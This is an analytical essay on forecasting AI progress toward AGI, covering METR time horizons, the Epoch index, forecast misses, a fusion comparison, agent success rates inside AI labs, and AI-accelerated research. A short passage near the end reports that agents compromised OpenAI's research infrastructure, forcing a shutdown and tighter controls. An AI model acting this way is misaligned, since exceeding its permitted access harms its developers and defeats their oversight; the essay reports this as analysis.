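The factor a is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Until September the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) on the index since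 October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

### Whether the steps are equal

METR's formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it, and fitted the shape of the relationship between difficulty and human time to the data.

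The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

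This matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay in the flat stretch. It can't explain the pace since then. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from 110 minutes to 12 hours. That is about 2.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.7 months, all above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They plotted the models' underlying ability scores without converting them into human time, and after rescaling, their plot almost coincided with METR's.

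Time horizons are hard to predict because METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond that. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if week-long tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than day-long ones, or stall while the models keep improving if week-long tasks are far harder.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no true unit. Temperature does have one, since a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. A pupil who gets six answers right on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but we wouldn't call the first pupil 50% better.

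The size of an improvement in time horizon depends on the scale used to measure it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the step to Opus 4.6 added more hours than all earlier progress combined. Measured in doublings, that step was 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The Epoch index doesn't use hours, but its intervals depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape.

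Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in benchmark design could look like a change in AI. The time horizon and the Epoch index both started rising faster in 2024. Lewis thinks a shared measurement flaw might explain this, in which case the two measures don't corroborate each other.

Lewis is right that we cannot use these scales to determine whether AI is "twice as capable" as last year or halfway to AGI. The same objection applies to sceptics who see a plateau in capability when scores approach 100%. But many useful predictions don't require a unit of capability. For example, a forecaster can predict when a model will complete software projects that take a person a month, and anyone can check whether the date was right.

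METR's human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

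A consistent error does not change the doubling time, because it raises or lowers every point on the plot by the same proportion, but an error that grows with the length of the task would. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would probably be faster than METR's figure.

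### How the forecasts fared

Most forecasts about other tests also underestimated progress, which is evidence that the trend is not an artefact of one test. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

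| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 50% time horizon (Cotra) | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March 2026 |
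| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Several of these misses came from one misjudgement. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and that many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. AI then stayed on the faster trend.

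He also misread low scores. On an S-curve, rising from 2% to 4% takes about as large a gain in capability as rising from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will be far too cautious.

Some people have expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* described.

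Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they predicted its economic effects much more accurately. Most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. This fits the distinction between a technology's arrival and its deployment.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous open problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a comparable open problem. Their median estimate was about 2054.

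AI did so in September 2026, when it settled the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and another of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. The proof-checking language Lean confirms the main result. (The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different question and the one prize problem solved earlier.)

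Few people expected this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that rank by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought a model might answer hard questions with known answers long before it could produce new ideas.

That reason resembles Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, but in mathematics, progress on the benchmark turned out to be progress toward new results. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in the same month that it reached 94% on FrontierMath, so the gap between the test and the real achievement was small. This is the best evidence so far that rising scores can predict arrival. But mathematicians can verify a proof step by step, and developers can reward a model for correct proofs, while few other kinds of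 research have results that can be checked so clearly.

### Fusion's triple product

Nuclear fusion is a harder test of the idea that steady progress leads to reaching the goal, because fusion scientists had an excellent measure of progress and improved it enormously. A fusion plant would release energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of two kinds of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be heated to well over 100 million degrees, which makes it a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. If the plasma loses heat faster than fusion supplies it, it cools down unless outside heating makes up the difference.

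In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good a plasma must be to produce useful energy. Physicists now usually express the requirement as the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Density is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre. Confinement time measures how well the machine insulates the plasma, and is roughly how long the heat would take to leak away.

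The reason for multiplying these three quantities is simple. In the useful range of temperatures, heating from fusion rises roughly with the square of the density and the square of the temperature. Heat loss is the energy stored in the plasma, which is proportional to density times temperature, divided by the confinement time. With n for density, T for temperature and τ for confinement time, the ratio of heating to loss is proportional to:

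n²T² ÷ (nT ÷ τ) = nTτ

For the usual fuel, the plasma keeps itself hot when the triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) reaches about 3 × 10^21, in units of nuclei per cubic metre, thousands of electronvolts and seconds. A plasma with 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre at 150 million degrees, or about 13 thousand electronvolts, reaches this threshold if its confinement time is 2.3 seconds.

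Between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, physicists raised the best triple product about ten-thousandfold. It doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U reached 1.5 × 10^21, half the required minimum. At that rate, the last doubling would have come by about 1998. A quarter of a century later, no machine that confines plasma with magnets had beaten JT-60U's record.

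The curve stopped partly because each gain had required a bigger machine, and no single country wanted to pay for the next one. ITER, an international reactor in southern France, will not generate electricity even if it works. Its partners signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to produce the first plasma in 2016, but in 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034.

The triple product also leaves out most of what a power station needs. The walls must survive years of neutron bombardment. The plant must make its own tritium, one of its two hydrogen fuels, because almost none occurs naturally. It must run for months at a time and sell electricity at a price people will pay.

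An American experiment showed how large the gap is between a result in fusion physics and a working power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, which compresses a pellet of fuel with lasers, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment released about 1% as much energy as it used. Muir can accept every point on the triple-product curve and still expect no commercial fusion before 2050.

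Fusion is a counterexample to the simple argument that AGI must be close because measures of AI keep improving. If anything, fusion scientists had a better measure, because Lawson derived it from physics and it came with a target, whereas no one can say what time horizon or index score would amount to AGI. AI's scores could stop improving for a similar reason, if developers can no longer afford ever more chips. The benchmarks may also leave out something essential, such as the ability to keep learning on the job.

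### Useful on the way up

The main difference is that AI models are useful long before they reach the goal. A fusion machine that achieves nine-tenths of the required triple product still produces no electricity for sale, but a model with a one-hour time horizon can already fix bugs in a paying customer's program. Fusion scientists also had to persuade governments to fund each larger machine, whereas AI companies can put revenue from sales towards the next model.

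Early use also exposes missing abilities sooner. Engineers cannot fully test the walls of a fusion plant until they have a machine that produces enough neutrons to damage them, so some of the most serious problems appear late. Customers in thousands of occupations try AI companies' models on real work and complain when the models fail. Developers may not be able to fix the problems those customers find, but they are less likely than fusion engineers to discover a new class of problems late in development.

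This makes the AI trend better evidence than fusion's was, but partial usefulness doesn't guarantee the final step. Robotaxis carried paying passengers for years while their makers were still working on how the cars handled rare situations. A model can be very valuable for coding without getting any closer to doing a manager's job.

### How far the trend can be extended

Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has been faster since then, which makes the projected dates earlier. The dates below start from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, the point at which METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable readings.

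| 50% time horizon on software tasks | Doublings from 16 hours | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2032 |

When growth is this fast, errors in the starting or required horizon have little effect on the predicted dates. If the starting horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates move by four months in the faster case and eight in the slower one. If AGI requires a horizon ten times longer than assumed, it should arrive only one or two years later.

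Mistakes about the shape of the curve matter much more. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. In 1996, a steady trend would also have fitted the past data on fusion's triple product well. The level and slope may also differ in actual workplaces. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds far shorter horizons and slower growth there than the benchmarks imply.

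The dates in the table are for software, which is only part of cognitive work, so they don't predict when AGI will arrive. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in the slowest kind of cognitive work are a thousandth as long as in software and grow at the same rate, they would reach any given length ten doublings later. That is three years at the November pace and nearly six at the older one, so a ten-year horizon in that work would arrive between 2032 and 2038. The assumption of equal rates is weak because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which is harder to use where success is slow to appear or difficult to define.

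## AI agents in research laboratories: benchmark scores against real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program marks most of the results. Such tests could miss an obstacle to AGI that appears only when people give AI long pieces of work that nobody has prepared for it. AI companies are a good place to look for such an obstacle, because their researchers get the newest models first and have good reason to hand over as much work as the models can manage.

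### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI published detailed figures twice in late 2026. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), covers researchers' sessions with coding agents, which are language-model programs that write code, run it and act on the results. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. An AI classifier then judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Leaving these out probably overstates the agents' success rate, because models do best on work whose results are easy to check.

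The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Part of the gap may be because monitoring mostly means looking for familiar warning signs, whereas serving code has to run fast and fit into a large existing system.

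Over the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for such interventions, because it assumes that someone is there to set the task and correct the agent.

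Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so the success rate across all of a researcher's work would be lower than 46%.

Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents on a large scale. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top researchers' use at $23,000 a day. For every workday of human labour, the research organisation ran 3.1 workdays of agent time. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would in effect have quadrupled its research staff. The company expects research to speed up by less than these figures suggest.

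### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

METR's S-curve is one way to compare this work with the benchmarks. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve through October's figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR measured almost the same horizon for GPT-5 in August 2025. By this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents did about as well on real research in October 2026 as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks 14 months earlier.

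The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger and that it discredits forecasts that extend the benchmark trend. He uses a model's score on the Epoch index to estimate the 80% horizon METR would find for it, then compares that estimate with the 80% horizon in the company's own data. The estimate is 33 times as long as the company's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those the two companies found.

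Naam also compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that benchmark scores imply for the most capable models of 1 September. That horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons in real work would be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The 26.7-hour figure, converted from another scale, looks too high. The best 80% horizon had reached about three hours in April, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about seven hours by September. Seven hours is about 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's lower ratio, so the lower ratio is the better one to discuss.

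Part of that ratio may arise because the two sets of estimates are based on different people. METR times people who are new to a project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their systems well, a job that METR would call ten hours long might count as one or two hours at OpenAI. That would explain much of a 33-fold gap even if the models were equally capable.

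Naam responds in an addendum to the objections that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A benchmark's designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers can easily ask for something that depends on a missing file or on an idea that doesn't work.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an agent's measured 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of the total, an agent must complete 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On METR's curve, a model succeeds 94% of the time on tasks about 1/25 as long as its 50% horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks 1/5 as long. The impossible tasks would therefore cut the agent's measured 80% horizon to a fifth of its true length. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent that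 completed all the others would only just reach 80%. OpenAI's classifier may have excluded some of these cases as uncertain, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Anthropic's results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI's figure is 46%, but the two companies' tasks may differ in length, difficulty and how much help people gave. Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

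The dates depend more on how the gap is changing than on its present size. If horizons in real work were 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grew at the same rate, they would reach any given length five doublings, or a year and a half, later. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, and OpenAI's figures support him. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. At that pace, the horizon in real research at OpenAI would reach one working month in about the spring of 2029, two years later than the benchmark trend implies. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these estimates extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it was fitted to. Difficulty also barely changes with task length in that range, as Nguyen and Fithian found for benchmark tasks, so small errors in the success rates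 can change the estimated horizon several-fold.

The growth rate is also uncertain because researchers changed what they delegated. OpenAI found that researchers handed over higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If October's three-hour tasks were harder than March's, the agents improved more than the success rates show. But researchers also learn which jobs agents can manage and how to instruct them, which would raise the success rates even if the models stayed the same.

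Naam has good evidence that a benchmark horizon does not carry over directly to a laboratory's daily work. But the evidence that progress in real work is much slower comes from a few months of data on a changing mix of tasks, and a doubling every five months would still be fast.

### How reliability changes with the length of a task

AGI will need far more than 50% reliability for much of the work people do. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to relate the two. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, with hours measured by human working time. Its success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over each further period of the same length:

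chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 25% chance of finishing an 80-hour task. Higher success rates require much shorter tasks. The table compares Ord's model with METR's S-curve, with the curve's slope set so that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task on METR's curve |
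|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 47 seconds |

If an agent's failure rate is constant, each added nine of reliability cuts the length of task it can complete about tenfold. Gaining a nine on tasks of a fixed length therefore requires the 50% horizon to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. That is 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and nearly two years, about the pace of Karpathy's team at Tesla, if it doubles every seven. At the faster rate, an agent that now completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 90% in about ten months and 99% about a year after that.

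AI models are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be 4 hours 40 minutes.

Agents also do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. If they complete 46% of tasks that take 2.8 hours, they should complete 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46), but OpenAI's figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%.

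Both departures would occur if the kind of task mattered more than its length. An agent that nearly always succeeds at some kinds of task and nearly always fails at others, whatever their length, will fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks near its horizon followed this pattern, and OpenAI's 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code also fit it.

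This helps people who use agents today, because they can learn which tasks to trust an agent with and get much better results than the average. It is less encouraging for AGI, which has to do nearly everything. If an agent fails at a kind of task because it lacks some ability, trying again will not help, so its developers have to find out what is missing.

If agents keep improving as they did from March to October, with the odds of success growing 2.9-fold every seven months, OpenAI's agents will complete 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided by early 2028 and 99% by the middle of 2029. Going from 90% to 99% would take about 16 months, somewhat longer than in Ord's model with the benchmark trend. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but at this rate it would still need help with about one in ten of these tasks.

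### Tasks that need judgement

METR has begun to test abilities that are hard to grade automatically. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes two such tasks. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judge the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments. METR had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

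The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reports differ on how well they designed evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's own wording should carry more weight, and it describes designs that have only just become acceptable. Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being worth building.

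METR had found a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

These results matter because a scientist who runs experiments perfectly but measures the wrong thing will learn little, and may not notice the mistake for months. Developers also have trouble training agents to make such choices well, because nobody can quickly score a decision about which direction to pursue. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

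Still, a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is fast. Models' judgement seems to lag behind their coding, but this result gives no sign that it has stopped improving.

### The abilities AI may be missing

People who expect a long delay usually name an ability that present models lack. Reliability is one, and three others come up often.

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. People who join a company get better at the work for years, but developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so whatever it learns during one project disappears unless someone stores it as text or trains the model again. In METR's timings, the staff who maintained a program worked far faster than skilled newcomers, and the agents performed like the newcomers. That gap gives a rough idea of how much the lack of continual learning could limit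 agents.

An agent that doesn't learn as people do can keep notes and read them before each session, and its developer can retrain the model every few months on records of its work. Notes work well for facts, such as where a company stores its data, but less well for skills that people cannot put into words. The growth of time horizons past 16 hours shows that models can manage long tasks without learning as people do, but not that they could replace someone whose value comes from ten years with the same customers.

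Data efficiency is how much an AI system learns from each example. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, roughly 50,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap because children also learn from sight, touch and experiment, but accounting for that probably wouldn't close it.

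Poor data efficiency did not stop AI from settling famous mathematical problems in 2026. A model can attempt millions of problems and have a program check the answers, so practice makes up for slow learning. The weakness is more serious where examples are scarce and a program can't produce more real ones, as with rare surgical complications, diplomatic negotiations and new scientific fields. Simulation can help only to the extent that it reproduces what matters about the real situation.

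Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models in a setting that recent training had not targeted, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If practising mathematics always made models more generally intelligent, and so better at unfamiliar problems, progress should have sped up there too.

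METR's judgement tasks also suggest that training on checkable problems carries over only partly to other work. The improvement in evaluation design suggests some carry-over, and Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks were among those where success rose by 50 points in six months. Sceptics are right that these weaknesses exist, but on the evidence of 2026, those in reliability and generalization are shrinking. Those in continual learning and data efficiency are harder to measure because developers have found many ways to avoid depending on these abilities.

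Waymo's engineers did not know which rare situations would cause trouble for self-driving cars until the cars encountered them. AI researchers, by contrast, have already identified several gaps that could delay AGI. Hundreds of them are working on those gaps with very large budgets, though they may still be overlooking another.

### AI that helps to build better AI

A fifth difference between AGI and the older deferred goals, and potentially the most important, is that a better AI model can help its developers build the next one by writing code, running experiments and looking for faults. A better artificial heart or a faster airliner does not help its designers in this way. An obstacle that would take human researchers ten years to overcome might take fewer with help from AI.

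The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use.

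METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution.

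The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

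On LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Anthropic cannot repeat a jump from a larger model every few months, so this rate might be a better guide to the next year than one that includes the jump, though it would still be a considerable acceleration.

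METR based its conclusion on more than the graph, but outsiders cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic and METR's staff saw the data, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question it found hard.

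Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company acknowledged the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

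The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

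### What could hold the acceleration back

Productivity figures from inside AI companies are usually far higher than METR's estimate of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written after Anthropic suggested a fourfold productivity gain, proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a fourfold gain means the company would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The paper considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

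The gap between code and progress arises because coding is only part of research. If AI made coding eight times faster and changed nothing else, a research project would go twice as fast only if coding had previously taken up 57% of its time. As AI speeds up the easy parts, the parts it can't do take up a larger share of the time. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and METR's judgement tasks suggest which ones these might be. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

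Computing power may be another bottleneck. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but the company notes that it also had much more compute. If experiments have to be large to be informative, as Erdil argues, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

AI can also create obstacles to research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it studied fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity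 to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. So far, such controls have mostly redirected research rather than stopping it. More capable models may need stricter controls, and a company that cannot trust its agents will have to spend more human time checking them.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and, by Mowshowitz's account, found none that would prevent further acceleration and no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted that analysis, so critics cannot see how METR dealt with compute or research judgement. In observations from September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

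Even without full automation, AI could speed up research enough to bring AGI much sooner. Suppose AGI were ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace, it would be five years away. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, it would be about eight years away, and at its upper figure of 3 times, about three. If the pace started at double and doubled again every year, AGI would take a little over two years. If new ideas became harder to find more quickly than AI improved, the pace would slow again and AGI would take longer than five years.

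All these calculations depend on the remaining work being similar to the work that has sped up. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. If the last obstacle to AGI is a kind of learning or judgement that nobody knows how to specify, a company could double its speed on everything else and still have to wait for someone to work out how to teach it.
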